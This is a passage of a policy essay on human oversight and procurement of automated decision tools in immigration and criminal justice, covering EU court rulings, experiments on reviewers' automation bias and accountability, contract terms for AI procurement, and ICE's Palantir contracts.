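The EU already screens airline passengers in a similar way. Airlines send booking data to a Passenger Information Unit in each country, which compares the data with watchlists and risk profiles. Unlike ETIAS, this screening covers EU citizens too.

The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's version of the scheme. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) that the underlying EU law was valid, but only if read narrowly. Countries could not routinely include flights within the EU unless they faced a genuine terrorist threat. They also could not use machine learning that changed its own criteria without human review, partly because it might be impossible to explain why the system had flagged a passenger.

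The court put particular weight on the human check. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people whom the automated screening identified turned out, on individual review, to be wrong matches. A screening rule does not have to be careless to produce such a result. Suppose 100 of 100,000 passengers are involved in serious crime. A rule that catches 60 of them and wrongly flags just 0.3% of everyone else will produce about 300 false hits, so

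300 / (300 + 60) = 5/6

of its hits will be wrong.

Reviewers should therefore reject most of these hits. If they rejected only 10% of the 360, they could remove at most 36 of the 300 errors, and at least 264 innocent passengers would still be under suspicion. For a tool like this, a low rejection rate would be a clear sign that the review was failing.

The court had already required in 2017 that a person re-examine each match, when it reviewed a planned agreement to share passenger data with Canada. In *Ligue des droits humains* it ruled that countries must give these reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match really points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit must keep records of the review, and the authorities must give its result priority over the automated result. Passengers must be able to understand how the screening works well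 enough to decide whether to go to court. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger, unless state security prevents it.

This describes human review much more fully than Article 14 does, but someone other than the reviewer still has to decide whether to keep a rule that is wrong five times out of six.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) keeps the restriction on solely automated decisions that Britain has relaxed. In 2023, the Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) made it much harder for an EU agency that buys a score from a company to argue that the company made no decision and that the agency's own decision was human.

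A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described the method in general terms but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, claimed to have decided nothing. Treating the score as the decision gave the woman a right to an explanation from SCHUFA.

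The same reasoning could apply to a government tool. If Tomas's contractor calculated his score on its own computers and sent it to an agency that nearly always followed it, the contractor might have made an automated decision under the GDPR. If the agency ran the software itself, any automated decision would be the agency's. Either way, the case officer's signature would not settle whether the decision was automated, and how often her agency departed from the score would be important evidence of how strongly it relied on it.

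*SCHUFA* does not make such scores illegal. EU or national law can authorise an automated decision if it includes suitable safeguards, and separate rules apply when the police handle data to investigate crime. The ruling leaves other courts to decide how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score. A Spanish official who refused 95% of the people flagged by a rule would probably be drawing strongly on it, but a rate of 50% would be harder to judge.

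### The case for banning some uses

While the EU was drafting the Act, digital rights and migrants' groups campaigned to ban several uses of AI at borders, including lie and emotion detectors, risk profiles of individual migrants, and forecasts used to stop people from reaching Europe. In 2023 the European Parliament supported a ban on emotion recognition at borders. The final Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It lists lie detectors for migration as high-risk. Yang and colleagues report that such detectors have been tested at EU borders.

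Supporters of a ban argue persuasively that officials cannot verify a software finding that an asylum seeker's expression suggests a lie in the same way they verify other results. An official can check a face match against fingerprints, or a name against a date of birth, but has nothing comparable to check an expression against. The official can only trust the software or ignore it, and there is no reason to have software that officials ought to ignore.

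The Act's bans also make the border rules look inconsistent. It prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, yet it lets agencies use AI to assess the risk that a traveller will migrate illegally. It bans emotion recognition at work because of the imbalance of power, but not in asylum interviews, where the imbalance is surely greater. The people affected are also badly placed to use any safeguard, since they may be abroad, have no lawyer and be unable to consult the register.

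As with IPIC's filters, human review also cannot correct an unfair pattern of selection. If a rule flags Colombians but not Canadians with the same intentions, the Spanish official will never see the Canadians' files, because the software will already have approved them.

National governments resisted the broader bans when they negotiated the Act. They argue that states have to decide whom to admit, and that a ban on software would not end profiling. When a border guard relies on a hunch about young Colombians, there is no rule for anyone to inspect or test. ETIAS, by contrast, should approve most people within minutes, requires an official to decide every refusal, and gives anyone refused a right to appeal. A broad ban could also stop harmless uses of the same technology, since an agency can use a forecast of arrivals to prepare beds as well as to send patrol boats.

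This defence works well for checks of names and documents but poorly for lie detectors, which add nothing an official can verify. Banning lie detectors seems better than supervising their use. Chatham House similarly suggests a ban or moratorium on opaque tools in general until people can explain their results.

Screening rules are a harder case because they can be tested. The Entry/Exit System, fully operational since April 2026, records who overstays, although many crossings have switched off its biometric checks. Frontex could use these records to see how often people who matched a rule overstayed. But travellers who are refused entry cannot overstay, so the records would cover only the flagged people whom officials let in. To test a rule properly, national units would have to admit a random sample of the applicants it flagged, excluding those with other warning signs, and compare them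 with similar travellers it had not flagged. If the two groups overstayed at the same rate, Frontex would have no good reason to keep the rule.

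## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

The EU's AI Act requires agencies to choose competent overseers, and ICE and the Home Office both defend their tools by saying that an official makes the decision. These safeguards work only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested whether lay volunteers, civil servants, bank staff and judges do. Fewer studies have tested whether reviewers do better when they have to answer for their decisions.

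Many of these experiments are several years old and used simple statistical scores, so their findings about the software's accuracy are out of date. Their findings about how people treat advice may still apply, although people may respond differently to a fluent argument from a language model than to a number.

### Lay reviewers with a risk score

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people in June 2018 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 American defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants also saw a prediction from a risk score that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in American courts. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what each had done after release.

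They scored every prediction with the formula

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who predicted a 30% risk for a defendant who behaved well would earn 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| Who predicted | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
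| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The tool helped participants, but they gained only 0.030 of a possible 0.051 points (59%). Most would have done better by copying it. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

Participants departed from the tool's prediction 59% of the time, so blind obedience does not explain this result. They were bad at choosing when to depart from it. They also raised the predicted risk in 30% of predictions for black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants. Green and Chen traced this gap mainly to criminal records, which were longer on average for black defendants. Participants treated a long record as a reason to go above the score, although the score already included it. Tomas's case officer would make the same mistake if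 she treated the missed hearing in his file as a further reason to detain him, since it already accounted for 20 of his 64 points.

The following year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting the score, with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. Some participants found the tool's prediction already filled in as their answer. Others saw which facts had raised or lowered the score, and others learned the true outcome after each case. People did best when they made their own prediction first, then saw the score and could revise their answer. Learning the outcomes did not reliably improve results. None of these conditions led participants to rely more on the tool when it was more accurate.

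Better predictions may not lead to better decisions, since a judge also has to weigh the risk against the harm of jailing someone. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied prediction and decision separately in an experiment with 2,140 lay participants. Seeing a score made people's estimates more accurate, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the pretrial task they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government loans for home improvements, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3% less aid. An agency that introduces a score may therefore make its policy stricter without anyone deciding to.

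### Civil servants and selective adherence

Lay volunteers have no training and little at stake, so studies of officials and other professionals are a better guide. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, which would have made participants follow the algorithm more readily than the expert.

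The researchers did find a different bias in the second experiment, when they varied the teacher's ethnic background. They call it selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction.

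The third experiment, with civil servants, found neither bias. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the researchers had no results for similar civil servants from before the scandal.

Selective adherence is hard to detect from the overall rate at which an agency's officers reject recommendations. Suppose officers review equal numbers of detention recommendations for Canadians and Colombians, and reject 30% of those for Canadians and 10% of those for Colombians. The overall rate of 20% looks healthy, but officers may be much less likely to reject a mistaken recommendation when it concerns a Colombian.

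The European Commission's Joint Research Centre directly tested whether overseers stop a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from an ordinary AI system that discriminated, and others from one the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias.

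The task concerned hiring and lending, so the result may not predict what immigration officers would do. But reviewers who see one applicant at a time have little chance of noticing a pattern, which is one likely reason for the result and applies to immigration officers too. In interviews, participants also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The European Commission concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

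Police officers in London using live face recognition in the field judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate, according to a study cited in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). American immigration officers whose employer describes a match as "definitive" have even less reason to doubt it.

### Judges and child welfare staff at work

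In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment in a working Wisconsin court. The tool adds up points for a defendant's age, charge and record to predict misconduct before trial. The judge saw the scores and a recommendation in a randomly selected group of cases and decided the rest without them. Without random selection, a judge might consult the tool mainly in difficult cases, and the tool would appear to cause bad outcomes that were due to the difficulty of the cases.

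The judge mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant promise to return without depositing money. The tool had little overall effect on these choices. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. The trial covered only one county, but *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, similarly concludes that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

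A small average effect can hide many bad overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who often overrode an algorithm and found that 90% of them did worse in those cases than the algorithm would have. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. A court that measured each judge's overrides this way could find the judges who override well and learn what they do differently.

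*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined how child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded to errors in a risk score that helps them decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. They overrode many of the errors, even though the county required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. They probably managed this because they had other information about the case, including the report that had prompted it. An officer who has only a score and the word "detain" has no such information to check the recommendation against.

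### Accountable for speed or for accuracy

Experiments on whether accountability makes reviewers more careful began in aviation. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which volunteers performed simulated flight tasks with an unreliable automated aid. People using such an aid may overlook a problem because the aid gives no alert, or follow its advice even when other instruments contradict it. Volunteers who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors than those with nothing to justify. Accountability for a narrower goal, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit.

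This is a warning for any agency that counts cases closed or people arrested. The immigration officers in Oregon who had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day were accountable for meeting that target, but it gave them no reason to check an address carefully.

Accountability also does not always have this effect. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator, making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In a small experiment with 52 students, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* compared aids that were right 60% and 80% of the time in a simulated search for enemies. The worse aid led to more mistakes, except among students who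 were accountable for their performance. Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject that surprisingly little research covers accountability in work with automation, since most earlier studies concerned people dealing with other people.

That older research helps to explain the mixed results. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished between accountability for a decision's outcome and accountability for how it was made. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. The audience's views should also be unknown, because people who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it.

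Accountability for outcomes can work well for forecasters, who eventually learn whether they were right. Detention officers learn whether they were right only about the people they release, so if their superiors judge them by outcomes, detention will look like the safer choice.

The supervisors who reviewed detention decisions in New York were close to the opposite of Lerner and Tetlock's ideal audience. They nearly always chose detention, so an officer could guess what they wanted. That may help explain why signed, written reasons did so little to increase releases after the settlement.

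Public scrutiny can also lead decision-makers to follow a tool's recommendations more often without making their decisions more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election, and the number of defendants who committed misconduct before trial changed little.

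### When the recommendation takes some of the blame

A judge under scrutiny might follow the tool more because, as Albright (2025) proposes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a recommendation makes some mistakes less damaging to the person who follows it. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, the judge can share the blame with whoever wrote the recommendation.

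Albright's model compares two costs to the judge's reputation. If the judge sets money bail, the expected cost is the chance that the defendant stays in jail, multiplied by the cost to the judge of having jailed them. If the judge requires no money, it is the chance of misconduct, multiplied by the cost of having released someone who misbehaves. The judge will set money bail when

P(jail) × C(jail) < P(misconduct) × C(misconduct).

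Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 8 points. The expected loss from bail is 4. Release has a 20% chance of ending in misconduct, a loss of 30 points, so its expected loss is 6 and the judge sets bail. If a recommendation to release halves the blame to 15 points, the expected loss from release falls to 3 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the chance of misconduct is still 20%.

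A June 2011 law in Kentucky provided an unusual opportunity to test this. Judges there already had access to a risk score, and the law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone with a low or moderate score. High-risk defendants got no recommendation. Because the state didn't change how it calculated the score, the recommendation should have made little difference if it merely conveyed information.

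Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions not to require money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above a score of 14, the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail. But the gap had been 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges reacted to the label "high risk". The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points, which is about 40% of the 16% rate just above the line.

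The law also required judges to consider the score, which complicates the estimate. Albright estimated that judges had already used the score in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the rest, which puts the recommendation's effect at 30% to 40% in these borderline cases. Decisions also became more lenient for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the label "low risk".

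The study is good evidence that recommendations influence judges, but weaker evidence about why. Albright did not measure the judges' fear of blame, and says only that the results are consistent with the theory. Judges may also have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or wanted to avoid giving a reason for an override, although a few words on the telephone were enough to meet that requirement. An earlier study of the same law, which Green and Chen summarise, found that release without money bail rose only slightly across Kentucky and then fell back towards its old level.

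If Albright is right, the removal of ICE's release recommendation in 2017 deprived officers of both advice and something to point to if a release went wrong. David Hausman has since found that ICE's release rate fell by half after the change, but Albright notes that the risk scores changed at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects.

The theory also implies that making reviewers more accountable can give them a stronger reason to follow the tool's recommendation, whether or not it is right, because they expect to be blamed for mistakes. The danger is greatest when the tool recommends detention, because a reviewer who rejects that advice risks blame they could avoid by accepting it.

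### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that none of these gives reliable protection. An agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a nominal reviewer. Officials with real discretion tend to use it badly. Meaningful oversight usually involves letting reviewers disagree with the software, explaining the software to them and telling them to consider everything relevant, but these measures have mostly failed in experiments. Explanations can even increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

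Green's more serious criticism is that oversight rules make flawed tools seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, since there is no reason to use a score that cannot change a sentence, and the court's reassurance means little if the score can.

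The rules can also shift blame to the people with the least control. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had put such a system into use.

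Green does not want to remove the human reviewer, but would require an agency to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. This would make the agency's leaders answer for the choice before anyone is harmed.

The evidence for the first part of the argument is more mixed than Green suggests. Much of it comes from lay volunteers, and the staff in Allegheny County caught many errors. Green accepts that better working methods could improve oversight. The argument about blame does not depend on the experiments, because somebody else would still have removed the release recommendation even if every officer in New York had been an excellent reviewer.

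Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect, because people can inspect its data and its goal and test how changing one fact affects its output. Human motives are much harder to examine, and people may not know their own. An auditor could remove the missed hearing from Tomas's record and see his score fall from 64 to 44, but could not make his case officer forget the hearing and decide again.

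In a separate study cited by Albright, Kleinberg and other colleagues estimated that letting an algorithm alone make bail decisions could cut the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. Green's critics can fairly ask whether unaided human judgement should be trusted by default.

But their reply depends on somebody having access. Tomas's contractor keeps its formula confidential, and the Home Office has kept the conditions in IPIC's rules secret. Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that the advantage requires rules on keeping and disclosing records. Testing the formula also cannot detect selective adherence, because that arises when people use it.

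### Better conditions for reviewers

The most practical lesson from the experiments is to have officials form a view before they see the recommendation. Green cites other research that supports this. A detention officer could record a provisional decision and the main reason for it, then open the score and explain any change of mind. This would take longer than pressing IPIC's accept button, and an officer who expected the score to decide the outcome might put little effort into the first answer. But the records would show how often the tool changed decisions and in which direction.

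Reviewers also need time and a source of information other than the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research linking complex tasks and time pressure to greater reliance on automation, and *Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence that a lighter mental workload reduces automation bias. According to Green, training helps somewhat but does not eliminate the bias. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

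If an agency makes reviewers accountable, it should question them about their accuracy and reasoning, whichever way they decide. The questioner should have no stake in a high detention rate. Officers should also know that if they release someone for good reasons, they won't be punished for a bad outcome alone. Otherwise, by Albright's logic, following the tool's recommendation becomes their best protection against blame.

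These measures may not work equally well in a detention office. Green and Chen tested their participants only on defendants whom courts had released, so their results leave out people judges considered too risky to release. Their participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions, whereas an immigration officer may get into more trouble for one release that goes wrong than for a hundred unnecessary detentions. But Green and Chen note that lay participants in similar experiments behaved much like real judges, so the results still give an agency good reason to doubt an untested claim that its reviewers catch mistakes.

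The agency can test that claim itself. It could show officers old files in which it has secretly replaced some correct recommendations with wrong ones, and count how many they catch. To learn whether the tool improves real decisions, it could copy the Wisconsin trial by showing the recommendation in only a random selection of cases. *Triage Score* (2026) sets out a method for comparing people alone, people with a tool and the tool alone, and applies it to a newer trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah. The method works partly because the researchers had all the information the judges saw, so an immigration agency would first have to keep a copy of what the officer saw on screen.

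## What a contract must contain for a public body to answer for a bought system

When a contractor supplies the software, the contract determines how much access the agency gets and how much it can explain. The agency needs access to plant wrong recommendations among real ones or to keep a copy of what each officer saw on screen. An official cannot tell a court why a missed hearing counts for 20 points if the contract lets the contractor keep the reason secret, change the number without notice or withhold the records.

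The best-known example is Britain's Post Office, whose branches began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied and run by the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, relying largely on Horizon's records. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and could change branch accounts remotely, but most defendants knew neither fact when they pleaded or stood trial. The Post Office also knew about some of the faults, so it needed both a right to see Fujitsu's log and a duty to tell the people it was prosecuting about known faults.

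### Two sets of standard terms

The White House budget office (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), as a companion to its memorandum on high-impact AI. It binds most federal agencies and applies to contracts they put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts they extend after that date. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a voluntary schedule that a public buyer can attach to a contract. The Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position.

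| Term | M-25-22 | EU model clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Required | Required, in the agency's own environment if it asks |
| Logs | No specific term | Contractor keeps those it controls and hands them over at the end; live access is optional |
| Notice of changes | Agencies should consider it | Updated documents after each substantial modification |
| Fault reporting | Encouraged | Contractor must correct faults at once and inform the agency |
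| Audit | Regular evaluation | Once a year and after any substantial modification |
| Evidence for appeals | Only through the rules on high-impact AI | Optional |
| Subcontractors | Agencies can favour bidders who disclose them | Contractor must describe third-party models and their licences |
| Right to suspend | Only through the rules on high-impact AI | A stop function in the software |
| Indemnity | None | Intellectual property, data protection and similar claims |

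A buyer can apply the European clauses to software that does not legally count as AI, by describing it in an annex. The clauses would then cover a points formula like the one used to score Tomas, which the AI Act and the American memoranda may leave out. M-25-22 also excludes national security systems, ordinary commercial products with some AI inside, and AI that a contractor chooses to use when the contract does not require it.

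A footnote in M-25-22 could mislead purchasing staff. It describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, but the memorandum it refers to requires only "a principal basis", which is easier to meet. A buyer who relied on the footnote might leave out safeguards that a tool such as ELITE arguably needs.

The Commission also offers a lighter version of its clauses for lower-risk systems. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, warns that this version has no default terms on corrective action or audit, so a buyer who starts from it may not notice they are missing. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* argues that even the light version may be excessive in many cases, which is a fair objection for a program that books meeting rooms but not for one that recommends detention.

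### Testing, logs and evidence for an appeal

Under M-25-22, an agency that evaluates a tool independently must choose its own test data, which the contractor cannot see and which must resemble the real cases as closely as possible. This stops the contractor from tuning its software to pass the test. The agency can let the contractor run the tests instead, but it must watch closely and demand detailed results.

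Access for testing can expose faults that an officer would never see in a single file. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, reports that ICE's retired Hurricane Score was higher for people ICE was already monitoring more closely, and the higher score could then justify still closer monitoring. A tester could find this in minutes by changing only the monitoring level in a file.

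The European clauses are weaker on who accepts the risks that remain after testing. The supplier must judge those risks acceptable, although the agency will have to answer for the tool. An agency using the clauses should also have one of its own officials sign to accept the risks. The clauses do require the "responsible persons" at the supplier to date and sign the test reports, so a court would have someone to question.

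An audit checks whether the contractor is meeting its obligations. Under the European clauses, auditors can interview the contractor's staff and visit its premises, and the agency can publish the auditors' conclusions. The agency pays for the audit and reimburses the contractor's reasonable costs, unless the audit finds that the contractor has breached its obligations.

Logs matter most after something has gone wrong. For Tomas, a useful log would record the version of the formula, the data it used, the points given for each fact, the threshold that day, how long the case officer had the file open and what she decided. The agency should own this log and hold its own copy from the start. Under the European clauses, an agency that did not choose the optional live access might have to ask the contractor for evidence of its own mistake.

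A person who appeals needs the part of the log about their own case. One optional European clause requires the contractor to supply whatever is needed to explain a particular result, including source code and training data, and lets the agency give it to the person affected. This clause should be compulsory for detention tools. M-25-22 only requires contractors to let agencies share test results internally, so a contract could still bar an agency from giving them to a detainee's lawyer.

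Agencies can also withhold evidence without a contractor's help. Mackler describes a tool that flags US asylum applications for closer scrutiny. The agency does not tell applicants about the flag, and its officers need special permission to raise the software's findings in an interview.

Contractors have a legitimate reason to hide a formula from competitors. But a judge can limit disclosure to the lawyers and experts in the case, and the contractor can agree to this in advance, while it is still trying to win the contract.

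### A language model in the chain

A tool's results can change without the contractor changing its own code if the tool depends on another company's model. Suppose Tomas's agency hires an integrator, a company that assembles a system from other companies' products, to build a tool that summarises each file for the case officer. The integrator uses a separate developer's language model. In March, the summary of Tomas's file mentions that he moved house before his hearing. In April, the developer replaces the model with a newer one that writes shorter summaries, and the summary no longer mentions the move.

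The developer knows that the model has changed, but not that a detention office relies on it. The integrator knows what the summaries are for but has not tested the new model on them. The agency knows only that the integrator has reported no changes, a report that is accurate only for the integrator's own code.

The European clauses would help somewhat, because the integrator would have to document the outside model, its licence terms and how the model had been adapted. But the integrator would have to update this documentation only after a "substantial modification", and the clauses do not require advance notice of changes. M-25-22 suggests that agencies consider requiring notice before a contractor adds new features. It also encourages them to require that each new version meet performance standards before use and that the contractor restore the old version if the new one fails.

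A safer contract would fix the model version and forbid any change until the agency had rerun its tests. It would also require the integrator to get the same promises from its own suppliers. If the developer would not promise to keep the old version available long enough for the agency to test the new one, the integrator would have to choose another developer or a model it could run on its own computers. A shorter summary would then reach the case officer only after somebody at the agency had approved it.

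Developers' usage policies put most of the responsibility for human review on the customer. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including migration and law enforcement. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review output in legal and certain other sensitive uses, but only when the output went to consumers, so this requirement would probably not have covered an internal summary for a detention officer.

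Such a policy gives the developer a reason to cut off a customer that has no reviewer, but it does not guarantee a good review. Tomas's case officer, who had fifteen minutes and a number on a screen, would arguably have satisfied OpenAI's rule. Tomas also could not have enforced the rule, because he was not a party to the agreement.

### Who makes the policy

Palantir's ImmigrationOS combines government and commercial data to help ICE choose and track people for deportation. Palantir tells its critics that it only provides the tools and does not decide whom the government targets, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System*. In an internal document quoted in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*, the company also argued that its work helps build transparency and accountability into enforcement.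 Amnesty International (2025) notes that Palantir's human rights policy acknowledges the UN's principles on business and human rights, which ask companies to avoid contributing to abuses through their own activities. A company that accepts those principles cannot hold its customer solely responsible for how its tools are used.

Chinmayi Sharma and Sam Adler of Fordham Law School go further and argue that technology companies have become a third governing power in American immigration, alongside the federal government and the states. They said in an interview, *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Hendrix, 2026), that policy now changes through contracts and code updates that the public never sees. A change that once required many officials to cooperate, any of whom could object or alert Congress, may now need only a few people at the White House and Palantir.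 In court, companies can try to withhold their algorithms as trade secrets, invoke national security or claim a contractor's immunity. It may also be unclear whether a person can challenge a single result from the software or must challenge the contract itself.

Sharma and Adler are right that code can change policy without public debate. Adler's example is ICE's removal of the release recommendation from its detention tool in 2017, but ICE headquarters controlled that tool's settings, so the case does not show a company changing policy. Vendors' power is easier to see in choices the customer never examines. In Tomas's case, the agency chose the threshold and the contractor chose the 20 points, so neither can truthfully say the other decided everything.

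A contract can make it true that the customer decided, as the companies say. It can list every weight, threshold and default setting in an annex, require an official to approve each one in writing, and forbid the contractor to change any of them without new approval. An honest contractor would then also have a written record of its instructions if someone sued it. A language model has too many internal settings to list, so its annex would instead contain the model's version, its written instructions, the test results and the permitted uses.

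### What ICE asked of Palantir

ICE awarded Palantir the ImmigrationOS contract without competition in April 2025, citing an "urgent and compelling need". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), ICE renewed the contract on 25 September, bringing its total value to about $60 million. M-25-22 began to apply to renewals five days later. The timing may be a coincidence, because the federal budget year ends on 30 September and agencies often sign contracts in its last weeks.

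ICE also planned to replace the case management system that holds its investigative records, in which an agent had listed people who filmed arrests in Maine. Its June 2025 notice, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DHS to sole-source Investigative Case Management (ICM) system contract to Palantir*, contained ten minimum requirements. The new system had to handle 5,000 users at once, answer 95% of searches within five seconds and be available 99% of the time. None of the ten requirements set a maximum error rate, provided for an outside audit or required an explanation for someone harmed by a record.

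ICE did address data ownership. A January 2026 notice, summarised in HigherGov's *Investigative Case Management (ICM) and Investigative Analytics (IA) System Modernization*, made ICE the owner of all transactional data (the case records) and required Palantir to return government information at no extra cost. Under the order of about $45.8 million that followed in June, ICE also owns the "derived analytical data", according to Biometric Update. This would include a link the software draws between a person and a car.

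Because ICE owns these links, Palantir cannot claim them as its own or charge ICE to get them back. But ownership does not give ICE an explanation of how the software drew a link, or ensure that the link is removed if the record behind it was wrong. ICE had already solved the problem of removal in another of its analytics systems. According to a 2023 privacy assessment, each analytical product in that system carries a tag pointing to its source records, and the system deletes the product automatically when the source disappears. An analyst can keep it only for an active investigation or case. The same rule in the Palantir order would have cost little and could have helped the observers in Maine.

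### Stopping the system and paying for harm

The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks, but an agency can comply only if it can work without the tool. ICE estimated that Palantir could deliver the new case system in ten months and that its rivals would need at least 18 to 24 months. If ICE ended the contract over a serious fault, it could spend two years without a replacement for the system that holds its official investigative records.

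In *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, Sharma (2026) argues that automated enforcement has no off switch. Sharma said in the interview with Hendrix that most of the smaller suppliers are easy to replace, so it would change little if one refused to take part, whereas Palantir holds the hub that connects them.

The best remedy is the ability to switch off one function without losing the rest. ICE could suspend the automatic links between people while keeping its case files open. But the first requirement in its notice was a single platform for case management and analytics, which may make the two harder to separate. The fallback is easier for Tomas's tool because officers can decide detention cases without a score, as they do when the computers are down.

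The contract also needs to specify who can order a suspension, because officials within the public body may disagree. Sharma recalls that the city council in Troy, New York, declined to renew a licence for number plate cameras, and that the mayor then declared an emergency to keep them running.

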